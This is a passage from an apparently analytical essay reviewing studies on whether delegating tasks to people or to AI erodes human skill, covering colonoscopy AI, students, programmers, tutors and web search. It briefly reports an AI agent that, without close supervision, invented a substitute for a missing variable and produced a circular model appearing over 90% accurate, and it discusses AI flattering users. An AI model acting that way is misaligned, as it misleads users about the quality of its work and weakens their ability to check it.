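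Organisations can also lose skills by delegating. In 2020 the British minister Theodore Agnew complained to senior officials that relying on management consultants "infantilises the civil service", because its best people miss the chance to work on difficult problems. Missing that work could plausibly keep them from developing skills, but Agnew was giving an opinion and had not tested anyone. *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency* (Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues, 2019) found that English hospital trusts that spent more on consultants tended to be less efficient. However, struggling hospitals may hire more consultants, and a hospital's efficiency is a poor measure of what its own managers could do unaided.

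An organisation can lose a skill without any person losing it. If a ministry hires consultants to design its computer systems, its own designers may leave for the consultancy and get better at the work there. The ministry can then no longer design a system itself. Evidence that governments or companies have lost skills this way is therefore weak evidence about what happens to an individual who delegates.

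Millions of people pay a financial adviser, but Tharp points out that we also lack the data to tell whether their own financial knowledge rises or falls. Tharp suspects it depends on the client. Some people want to stop thinking about money altogether, while others want to know how the adviser's software works and may learn a good deal.

### What delegators gain

People learn some skills by delegating, which the case against delegation often leaves out. A manager who delegates a report has to explain what it is for, decide whom to trust with it and recognise whether the result is any good. Wegner's experiment with couples measured a version of one of these skills, knowing whom to ask. This is useful, though it isn't knowledge of the subject itself. Asked separately which of them knew more about each of seven subjects, partners agreed on 5.5 on average, compared with about 4 for pairs of strangers.

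Managers who teach their staff may also keep more of the original skill. *Educational Outcomes of Tutoring* (Cohen, Kulik and Kulik, 1982) reviewed 65 evaluations of school tutoring programmes, many of which used pupils as tutors. The tutors ended up about a third of a standard deviation ahead of similar pupils who had not tutored. Explaining something requires recalling and organising it, which is the kind of practice that strengthens memory. The finding may not apply to executives, because they often delegate to specialists who know more than they do and need no teaching.

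There is little direct evidence that years of managing make people better at judging or briefing, or worse at technical work. Judging also requires some of the underlying skill. Hsu notes that even a widow who plans to hand her finances to a professional has to know enough to choose an honest one and notice if she is being cheated. Delegating well may therefore depend on a skill that delegation erodes.

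Delegation also gets more done, and it can do so even when the helper is worse at the task. Suppose Ana needs two hours for a month's accounts and two for a month's household repairs, while Ben needs three hours for the accounts and six for the repairs. If Ana does the accounts and Ben the repairs, they spend eight hours. If they swap, they spend five, so leaving the accounts to Ben saves three hours even though Ana is faster at both jobs. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Tharp uses it to explain why the partner who knows more about money does not always manage the money.

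Delegation could still be the right choice here, even though it leads the more skilled person to stop practising. The couple saves 36 hours a year, and Ana's skill with accounts matters only if Ben can no longer do them. Tharp estimates that a 25-year-old man has about a 3.8% chance of dying before 50, and a woman about 2.3%. Divorce adds to the risk, but a young couple might reasonably accept that risk, particularly if Ana is willing to relearn the skill or pay for help. The calculation changes as they get older, because one of them will almost certainly have to manage alone eventually.

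### What can be said about executives

Unlike most of the delegating partners, executives usually had the skill before they delegated it. They have more to lose, but should also find it easier to relearn. We therefore can't use evidence that people fail to learn about money while their spouse handles it to estimate how much of an existing skill an executive would lose.

Even so, executives probably get worse at the tasks they stop doing, unless they review their staff's work closely enough to stay in practice. This is inferred from what is known about practice in general. No one has measured the loss in executives, so it can't be compared with the loss from delegating to AI.

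The findings on couples suggest that executives who delegate financial modeling may also stop following the subject, like the partners who skipped the expert information. The wives in Hsu's study learned when they could see that they would soon need the knowledge, but a chief executive may never expect to build another model. This would matter most if executives could no longer tell a sound model from a bad one, since they are still responsible for decisions based on other people's analysis. Researchers could test this by giving experienced executives and working analysts the same reports, with deliberate errors in them, and counting how many errors each group found.

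## What delegating to AI does to skill

The effect of an AI on skill is easier to test than that of a spouse or an analyst. Researchers can give an AI assistant to a random half of a group, take it away again and compare everyone's unaided work. Most of these experiments involve people learning something new, so they are about never-skilling. The best-known evidence that AI erodes a skill people already have comes from hospitals, but it relies on a weaker method, comparing the same doctors' results before and after they got the AI.

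### Expert doctors with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera on a flexible tube through the large bowel, partly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now watch the video and mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctor delegates some of the spotting but still steers the camera, decides which marked growths are real and removes the real ones.

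Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021, in a trial that used it on some days and not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without it afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

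All the doctors got the AI within a few weeks of each other, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall in detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions trends over time, differences between patients and the season. In January 2022, for example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma had fallen by 31%. But the new patients may have differed in other ways, and the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent looking. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, which can happen by chance when unusually good results return to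 normal.

The results with the AI switched on add to the doubt. That same winter, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 patients they examined with AI. This is lower than their unaided rate in the autumn, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had lost only some of their ability to spot adenomas, the tool should have made up for at least part of the loss. A change in the patients, however, would have lowered the winter rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials exaggerate the benefits of these tools. The AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%, but perhaps only because the doctors had become worse without it.

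Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for experts to forget what an adenoma looks like. In the period the researchers counted, each doctor did an average of about 40 colonoscopies with the AI and nearly as many without it. In Tatel's review of physical skills, people who stopped practising altogether took more than six months to lose half the accuracy they had gained from training.

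Attention could change much faster than skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's marks may search less thoroughly without them. This would harm patients just as much as a loss of skill, but the doctor could probably correct the habit faster than relearn a skill.

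Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpreted the result more favourably in a letter to the journal with the same title as the study. They argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a job, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as making sure the camera covers the whole bowel wall. They call this skill reallocation and think it becomes unsafe only if doctors can no longer manage when the AI fails, so they recommend regular work with the AI switched off. The study did not measure whether the doctors improved at anything else. Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but so few patients had one that a real change could have gone unnoticed. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors said they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

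### Later studies of colonoscopy

Two later studies found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) 5 mm or larger. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% while using it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided results changed significantly between the first phase and the last.

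When the Polish doctors did colonoscopies without AI, they were still using it on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may therefore have been real but temporary. For the experienced Norwegians, the confidence interval ran from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so a lasting fall as large as the 31% estimated for the Polish doctors looks unlikely.

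Other explanations could also reconcile the two results. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also excluded the smallest growths. If doctors who get used to AI mainly miss small growths, both studies could be right. That would also fit the steady number of advanced adenomas in Poland. The results for less experienced doctors are harder to interpret. On average, 17 months passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did at most 25 colonoscopies in the last phase.

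The other study, by Okumura and colleagues, covered 53 doctors and 4,712 colonoscopies over three years. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving in their unaided work after the AI was introduced, while the weaker ones did not change significantly. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial about the study, calls this reassuring but notes that all the data came from one centre and that some of the team had developed the AI. Pedersen and colleagues add that doctors may get better or worse over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

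We know even less about trainees, who have the most to lose from missed practice. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* (2026) reviewed randomised trials and found that trainees detected more adenomas when using AI, but none of the trials tested them afterwards without it.

### Students and programmers

Experiments on learning usually include the unaided test that those trials left out. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises one by Bastani and colleagues (2025), in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with an ordinary chatbot and others with an AI tutor that gave hints. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% but lowered grades in a later exam without AI by 17%. The tutor also raised practice grades, and its users did no worse in the exam.

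*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that students with the tutor did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI. The tutor helped them while they were using it, but the benefit didn't last. Students with the chatbot fared worse, learning less without realising it. Because the researchers decided who got which version, the difference must come from how the two versions worked and not from the kind of student who preferred each.

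Some forms of AI help do leave people more skilled. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people practised stitching wounds in kidney tissue with a surgical robot. An AI showed them the path an expert's instruments would take, but they had to make every stitch themselves. In later sessions without the guidance, they did better than a comparison group.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made Python code that none of them had used before. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI assistant for help, including the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the marks (the paper gives it as 17%). They were also not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some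 spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which should be useful practice, based on research on memory. The gap is a problem if programmers are to supervise AI, because they will need to find errors in code they did not write. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which write code with little input from the user. Shen did the work on a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, where Tamkin works.

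Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they used it. Four people who had the AI write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two who had it write the code and then asked questions until they understood it averaged 86%. Four who wrote some code themselves but kept asking the AI to check and fix it had the lowest average, 24%, even though they were actively working. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the figures are only suggestive. The quiz also came right after the tasks, and a programmer who kept using Trio at work might soon catch up.

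### Fifteen minutes of fractions

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, by Liu and colleagues, reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone finished with three fraction problems to do without help. People who had practised with AI solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while people who had practised alone solved 74% and skipped 11%. Wrong answers did not reduce anyone's pay, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

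Most of this gap may have come from how the researchers decided whose results to count. They wanted to leave out people who could not do basic fractions, so they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. But people with an AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with a simple attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people who practised alone and only 6 of the 191 who had the AI. The AI group therefore probably still included many people who were bad at fractions.

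A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If both groups started with the same share of such people, they made up about 24% of those left in the AI group. Suppose they solved one final problem in ten, and that the AI did no harm to anyone. The other 76% would then have solved 74% of the problems, like the people who practised alone, and the average for the AI group would have been

0.76 × 74% + 0.24 × 10% ≈ 59%.

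That is almost the 57% the researchers observed, so the first experiment is weak evidence that AI does any harm, even though its numbers are the most striking.

Liu and colleagues designed a second experiment, with 667 people, to avoid this problem. Everyone began with three easy problems without help, and the researchers used those results to decide whom to exclude. This time they excluded similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the people without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, in case losing something from the screen was distracting. People who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. The AI users also skipped slightly more problems, 10% against 7%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

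The second experiment gives a much better estimate, but some of the six-point gap could still reflect differences in the groups' instructions. The researchers encouraged people without AI to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the others to use the AI.

The third experiment tested reading comprehension in 168 people, after exclusions. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly, compared with 89% for the others, and skipped 8%, compared with 1%. Skipped questions counted as wrong, so skipping could account for up to about half the gap in both the second and third experiments. The people who used AI may have become less willing to try as well as learning less, but the test came immediately afterwards, so it can't show how long either effect lasts.

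People in the second experiment also reported how they had used the AI. The 61% who said they had mainly taken answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Because people chose how to use the AI, these results don't establish that taking answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe.

But people chose how to use the AI, and those who take answers may differ from those who ask for hints. The remaining 12%, who said they had not used the AI at all, practised alone just like the group without AI, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for that group. The AI cannot have caused that gap, so these people were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. By the same reasoning, the people who took answers may have been weaker or less interested. Scores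 on the three easy problems at the beginning did not differ significantly between the groups, but easy problems are a poor test of who will cope with hard ones. To find out whether taking answers causes the damage, researchers would have to randomly assign people to get answers or hints, much as Bastani and colleagues did.

### An experiment that found no significant loss

Maier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with fractions in August 2026, but their AI assistant explained how to approach a problem and gave the full answer only if someone explicitly asked for it. People who had practised with this assistant solved 62% of the problems in the final test, compared with 65% for people who had practised without AI. The difference was not significant.

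This does not contradict the earlier experiments as much as it seems to. The gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was only 0.2 standard deviations, and Maier and colleagues planned a sample large enough to detect a gap of 0.3. Their comparison involved 283 people, and its confidence interval ran from a 58% fall in the odds of solving a problem to a 51% rise, so they could easily have missed a loss of six percentage points.

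People may also have lost less skill because they delegated less. Only 39% of those with the standard assistant ever asked for a complete answer, and on average they did so on 18% of the practice problems. Complete answers were more common in the studies that found a loss.

| Study | Use of complete answers | Unaided result after using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | Most practice conversations included a request for a solution | Exam grades 17% lower |
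| Shen and Tamkin | 16 of 25 people had the AI write code, and 4 of them asked for nothing else | Quiz score lower by 15% of the marks |
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | 61% of people mainly took answers | 71% solved, against 77% without AI |
| Maier and colleagues | 39% of people ever asked for a complete answer | 62% solved, against 65% without AI (not significant) |

The middle column counts conversations in one study and people in the others, so the figures are not strictly comparable. The studies also differed in tasks, participants and what people knew about the test. Maier and colleagues told people they would take a test without AI, which may have given them a reason to learn, as approaching widowhood seemed to do for the wives in Hsu's study. Still, the table fits the idea that people lose little by having an AI available if they rarely let it do the whole task.

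Maier and colleagues also tested two ways to discourage people from taking answers from the AI. Some people received a short message after each problem, describing how they had used the AI, what that meant for their practice and what to notice next time. Others earned 10 points for a correct answer if they had asked the AI for no more than guidance, but only 1 point if they had asked for the full answer. Another group received both the messages and the points.

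The messages roughly halved the odds of someone asking for a complete answer on a given problem. People who received them without the points solved 67% of the final problems, slightly more than people who had never had the AI. The evidence for this benefit is weak. The result was statistically significant only because the researchers had decided in advance to test for an improvement rather than a change in either direction, and the confidence interval just included no effect. The messages also did not noticeably improve people's predictions of their own scores, so they may have worked more as a reminder than by helping people judge their own ability.

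The points had no significant effect on answers or test scores. People with the points used the AI on fewer problems, but when they did use it, they still mostly asked for the complete answer. A company that simply penalised staff for using AI might get a similar result.

### Months and years of use

Other researchers have studied months or years of use, mostly with weaker methods. Yao followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI use would probably leave, in which someone solves more problems on the first attempt and makes fewer quick corrections.

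For most users, showing the pattern more strongly after ChatGPT's release was associated with slower improvement. A difference of one standard deviation corresponded to gaining about 18 fewer rating points, which is 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached either of two elite contests that ban AI, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the university contest, people whose practice shifted further towards the pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although the evidence was borderline.

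Yao's explanation is that the ban on AI in qualifying rounds filters out people who let it do their practice and lets through those who use it to practise better. That is plausible, but a programmer who is improving for other reasons will also solve more problems at the first attempt. The pattern also did not spread in step with the release of any particular AI tool. The study includes only people who qualified, so it leaves out anyone whom AI held back from qualifying. If the pattern does reflect AI use, the study is evidence that some very good programmers can use AI heavily without obvious harm, but not that AI made them better.

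Chess players have trained with computers for much longer. Yao cites research in which this training raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, mostly among weaker players. A chess computer usually plays as the opponent, so the player still has to choose every move.

Customer-service workers provide some encouraging evidence from ordinary jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied call-centre workers who got an AI assistant. It raised the number of problems they resolved by an average of 15% and helped the newest and least skilled workers most. According to Yao's summary, when the assistant stopped working for a while, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from it, though some of the improvement could have come from experience, and speed is only part of doing the job well. Still, we would not expect this result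 if using the assistant had eroded their skill.

A field experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, comes closest to the long workplace trial needed to compare human and AI helpers, although nobody in it had a human helper. For three months, Autor and colleagues gave AI to some practising lawyers and not to others. Lawyers drafted better documents with the AI. In a later task without AI, senior lawyers who had used it did better than those who had not. Junior lawyers who had used it did about the same on average as those who had not, but more of them did either well or poorly. Autor and colleagues think AI helped some juniors learn faster but replaced learning for others.

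The senior lawyers' results are the best evidence against the idea that AI quickly erodes experts' skills. These lawyers already knew how to draft a patent and could presumably judge what the AI wrote, so reading its drafts may have taught them something. Junior lawyers may not be able to tell a good draft from a bad one, and some of them may lose skill even when the average effect is zero.

### Decay and recovery

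These experiments are good evidence that people learn less from a task when an AI does most of it for them. The best estimates of the effect in short sessions are modest, and most don't cover the following week. However, a randomised trial by Barcaui, which Liu and colleagues cite, found a lasting disadvantage among undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework. These findings are consistent with the benefits of hints and guided practice, where the learner still does the work.

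The case for long-term decay is much weaker. It depends heavily on one Polish colonoscopy study whose result has several other possible explanations, and the experiment with senior lawyers is evidence against it. But neither study shows what happens to experts who delegate nearly everything for years. The colonoscopy tool only marks spots on the screen, and the Polish doctors worked without it about half the time. Three months may also be too short to reveal a decline as slow as the one in the worked example of skill and practice.

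Someone who has AI agents write all their code is delegating much more than the people in any of these studies. If they also stop reading the code, general research on disuse is good reason to expect their skill to fade, but we can't tell from it whether they would lose skill any faster than a manager who left the programming to a team.

Recovery has been studied least. The Norwegian results are compatible with a loss of skill that disappears once doctors return to working without AI, but the researchers did not observe a loss followed by a recovery. Measuring recovery would require testing people repeatedly after removing the AI and recording how much practice they needed to reach their old standard.

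## Does it matter whether the helper is a person or an AI?

One simple argument, which we can call the equal-loss argument, is that delegating to an AI erodes skill as much as delegating to a person. People keep a skill by practising it, and someone who delegates a task misses the practice, whoever does the task instead. Two managers who each delegate forty reports should therefore lose the same amount of skill, even if one uses an analyst and the other uses an AI.

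Research on practice and disuse supports the argument's first premise. The second premise is weaker, because delegating a task seldom removes all the practice. The manager still has to explain what the report is for, and may dispute points in the draft or check its figures. Delegating the same amount of work to a person or an AI erodes skill equally only if both leave the manager with the same amount of thinking to do, which is an unsupported assumption.

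Sometimes help adds to a skill. In *Tool and Trainer* (2025), people practised diagnosing cancer with full AI assistance on their first 15 cases and none after that. They got 87.7% of the later cases right, compared with 77.8% for people who had never had the AI and 82.4% for people whose AI only highlighted nodules and estimated the chance that they were malignant. The AI's answers seem to have given the first group examples to learn from, so delegating increased their skill.

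### Two assistants behind a screen

Suppose a manager sends requests through a text window and gets reports back. Some weeks a person answers and other weeks an AI does, but the manager can't tell which. Both write the same reports, ask the same questions, take the same time and charge the same price. The manager therefore reads, writes and thinks the same things in either case, so the effect on the manager's skill must be the same.

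This is almost true by definition, since the screen removes every difference that could affect the manager. But it rules out the idea that AI is harmful simply because it is AI. If delegating to AI erodes more skill per task than delegating to people, it must be because typical AI helpers behave differently from typical human ones, or because people believe different things about them.

Beliefs about the helper could matter a good deal. In Ward and Lynch's experiment, people learned less about a subject when they thought their partner already knew about it. Cash and colleagues describe similar findings that people who can store information on a computer put less effort into learning it and later remember less. A manager who expects an AI to be available for life might learn less from the same report than one whose analyst could resign next month. But a manager who distrusts AI might read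 its reports more closely.

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports an experiment that, much like the screen, hid whether a partner was a person or an AI. People played 50 rounds of a game in which one partner describes an abstract figure and the other has to pick it out. The researchers randomly assigned each person a human partner or GPT-5, called both a "partner", and made those with the AI wait a while, as if for a human match. People and AI systems both learned to form conventions, such as a shared name for a figure, but not with each other. The study measured communication, not skill, but it shows that the two kinds of helper can behave differently even when people aren't told which one they have.

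### Experiments with human and AI tutors

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to delegate tasks to a human or an AI and then tested them without help. The closest experiments compare human and AI tutors, but tutors help students do the work instead of doing it for them.

The largest study, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), tested 2,383 students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. Each student took a test, spent an hour with a human tutor by video, with an AI tutor by text chat, or watching unrelated videos, and then took another test alone. Students with an AI tutor improved by about six percentage points more than those who watched the videos. They improved by 0.58 points less than students with a human tutor, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more. The AI tutor may therefore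 have been worse, but not by much. The result was less certain for the verbal questions alone, where the study could not establish that the tutors were equally good. The company Handshake AI funded the study.

A British trial came closer to hiding whether the tutor was a person or an AI, because pupils used the same chat window for both. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) studied 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 who were learning mathematics online. Pupils who got a question wrong received a written hint, a chat with a human tutor, or a chat with LearnLM, an AI that Google had adapted for teaching. A human tutor approved or rewrote each of LearnLM's messages. Pupils who had chatted with the supervised AI then answered 66.2% of the first questions on the next topic correctly, compared with 60.7% for those with a human tutor and 56.2% for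 those with hints. The difference between the two kinds of tutor could be due to chance, since its interval ran from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points and so included zero.

Both trials suggest that people can learn about as much from an AI as from a person when the two do a similar job. That fits the thought experiment. However, the students still had to solve the problems themselves, so we can't tell from the trials whether a manager who delegates a whole report loses as much skill when an analyst writes it as when an AI does.

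### Summaries and searches

Melumad and Yun's comparison of AI with web search is a useful substitute, because the AI did take over part of the work. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 people in all, according to the abstract in Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). People learned about a topic from either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for a friend without using either. The ChatGPT users spent less time learning and wrote shorter, less distinctive advice.

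Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that in some of the tests, AI users learned less deeply even though both groups received identical facts. This counts against the explanation that ChatGPT gave people worse information. In another experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing where it came from, and found the advice based on AI less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

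Yun told New Mexico State University that search makes people compare and combine sources, while an AI does that work for them and gives them a single summary. If that is right, a summary written by a person should have the same effect. A manager would probably learn less from a research assistant's one-page digest than from a stack of articles the assistant had marked. Melumad and Yun could test this by adding a group who read the same summary as the ChatGPT users but believe that a person wrote it. If that group's advice were as shallow as the ChatGPT users' advice, the result would support the equal-loss argument.

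These experiments provide limited evidence about skill because they measured what people knew about a topic, not whether they got worse at research. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice. People who had to act on what they learned might have read the summary more carefully or asked the AI more questions.

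### Helpers that refuse or teach

If the thinking left to the delegator is what counts, a difference between human and AI helpers matters only if it changes that thinking. The most familiar difference is that a good human helper sometimes refuses to help, while AI tends not to. Liu and colleagues imagine a mentor whose student keeps asking for solutions to coding problems. Eventually the mentor notices that the student is only learning to rely on help, and stops to talk about persistence and practice. Liu and colleagues argue that current AI systems give complete answers at once and never refuse, except for safety reasons.

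The contrast is plausible, but their experiments did not test it because no participant had a mentor. It also compares one of the best kinds of human helper with an ordinary AI. A mentor is supposed to improve the student, but other human helpers, such as a chief executive's analysts, are employed to do the work. Sabinus's slaves supplied him with verses on demand, and nothing in Seneca's letter suggests that they tried to teach him any.

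An AI can also act like a mentor, as the tutor that gave hints in Bastani and colleagues' experiment did. In the British trial, the AI, LearnLM, was sometimes stricter than the human tutors. Of the tutors' edits to its messages, 44.3% adjusted the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. One tutor described pupils who had found the answer and wanted to leave while LearnLM was still asking them to explain it.

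A teaching style doesn't guarantee learning, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* describes a trial in which 452 programming students in Munich did a 90-minute exercise with an AI tutor, ordinary ChatGPT or no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither learned more than the group without AI. The ChatGPT group didn't learn noticeably less either, which casts doubt on the idea that an AI that never refuses always does harm.

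Liu and colleagues suggest that speed might matter too. Someone who gets answers in seconds may start to expect every task to take seconds, so working alone feels harder than before. A colleague who takes two days would not have this effect. If they are right, speed affects the loss per task as well as how much people delegate, but their experiments did not vary speed. When the learner is still doing the work, speed may even help. In the mathematics part of Northcutt and colleagues' study, faster AI replies were associated with more messages from the student, more correct practice and larger gains.

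### Briefing the helper

Asking for help can take thought. Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, had people solve Connect Four and Othello puzzles with an AI coach, then solve similar ones alone. The coach always had access to the best next move and would give it if asked. People who explained their own reasoning to the coach tended to do better alone (a correlation of 0.36), while those who asked directly for the answer tended to do worse (−0.22). Players also did better alone if the AI had explained the position to them, and worse if it had told them what to play.

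Everyone had the same AI with access to the same correct moves, so the results fit the view that how people interact with a helper matters more than who or what the helper is. But the better players may have had more reasoning to explain. The researchers excluded people who seemed to be experts, but they measured the others' ability before the AI joined in only by a self-rating, one unaided move and the player's confidence in that move.

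It is not clear whether people think harder when they brief a person than when they brief an AI. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (2026), programmers worked with an AI, either alone or with another person. They rated collaborative learning at 4.63 on average when working alone with the AI, and between half a point and a point higher when they also had a human partner. One said it was easier to share thoughts aloud with a partner than with AI. These are the programmers' impressions rather than test results, and the partner shared the work as a peer instead of taking it over as an assistant would.

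An experienced human assistant may need less briefing than an AI. A director who has worked with the same assistant for ten years can say "the usual, but shorter" and get the right document. A new temp would need to be told who the readers are, what they already know and what the document should persuade them to do. If people struggle to form conventions with AI, as they did in the game with abstract figures, they may have to explain themselves in full each time, which would keep them thinking. Users would lose this accidental benefit if the AI remembered their preferences.

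AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, tend to have the opposite effect. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) note in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* that the software increasingly makes it easy to waive approvals and let the agent carry on. A human contractor can also work for months without asking anything, but a client can insist on regular meetings, just as an agent's user can insist on approving each step. How much thinking the client or user still does depends on the arrangement they choose, and they probably do the least under the easiest one.

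### Flattery and hidden mistakes

When a helper praises a bad plan, the person who made the plan misses out on correction. If Schmidt's theory of learning applies to mental work, false praise should make practice less useful. This gives some support to xinayder's worry that AI tends to confirm what its user already thinks. But flattery can do this damage only when the delegator has contributed something the helper could praise. Someone who delegates an entire report with a one-line request has made few choices for the helper to criticise.

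Human assistants flatter too, and employees have an obvious reason to flatter a boss who decides their pay. Users can ask an AI to find faults in their work, and LearnLM challenged pupils more than some of them wanted. Liu and colleagues cite research on flattery by AI, but none of the experiments described here, including theirs, tests whether people with a flattering helper end up less skilled. Researchers could easily test this by giving two groups the same AI with different instructions about criticism.

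Hidden mistakes are better documented. Ma and colleagues gave 20 professionals at a large technology company half an hour to build a model predicting which employees would leave, with help from an AI agent. The data did not record who had left. Without close supervision, the agent tended to make up a substitute for that missing variable using some of the others, then "predict" it from those same variables. The model appeared to be more than 90% accurate, but the figure was meaningless. Of the 15 people who trained a model, 11 handed in one with this fault. None of the participants with little data science expertise realised that their model was circular, and only two of the experts did.

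People who understood their own work well completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the others. Expertise did not make up for staying out of the work, and three of the eight experts could answer none of the questions about what they had made. The study was small and did not measure whether anyone lost skill, but it suggests that people who delegate most of a task to an agent may get very little practice from reviewing the result.

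Suppose a helper's mistakes are so well hidden that checking a task gives only 0.1 times as much practice as doing it, instead of the 0.3 assumed in the earlier example. Someone who does a tenth of the tasks and checks the rest then settles at a skill level of 0.54 instead of 0.75. So a helper whose errors are hard to see can erode skill more, even if its user checks all of its work.

Nobody in the study delegated to a person, so we don't know whether a human analyst's mistakes would have been easier to catch. An analyst might have asked what to do about the missing information, or might have made the same error and presented it just as confidently, as consultants sometimes do. A better AI could also point out the problem at the start. However, very reliable helpers, whether people or AIs, create another problem, because people have little reason to check work that is nearly always right.

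### Taking over every stage

Most human helpers cover only part of a job. A director might have one person find the figures, another write the speech and a lawyer check it, but would still have to decide what the speech should say and fit the pieces together. An AI can do all of this in one conversation.

Voinea, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The calculator analogy*, describe tool use as a sequence of input, transformation and output. Someone splitting a restaurant bill with a calculator has to decide which numbers to enter and whether to divide or subtract, and then interpret the result. The calculator does only the transformation. A language model can suggest what the problem is, solve it and explain what the answer means.

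Delegating every stage of a task could increase the loss of skill in two ways. A lawyer who delegates every stage of a contract misses practice at several skills at once. Each skill may also fade faster because the lawyer no longer does related work that could maintain it, as other operations seem to have done for the bypass surgeons. No experiment has varied only the number of stages a helper takes over, so the size of either effect is unknown.

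General-purpose AI systems attempt every part of a job by default, whereas a person who can do every part well is rare and expensive. The typical AI and the typical human assistant probably differ more in how much of a job they attempt than in whether they flatter or refuse. There are exceptions on both sides. A large law firm's client may contribute only a goal and a signature, and some executives have a chief of staff who manages every stage. Some AI tools, like the one that marks growths during a colonoscopy, have a narrower role than any human assistant.

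### Writing, calculators and new skills

Some people think the worry is too old to take seriously. In *Will AI stretch our minds*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah retells a story from Plato's *Phaedrus* in which the god Thoth offers writing to King Thamus. Thamus replies that writing will make people forgetful, and that they will mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. Socrates agrees, and complains that a written text is the same for every reader and can't answer questions.

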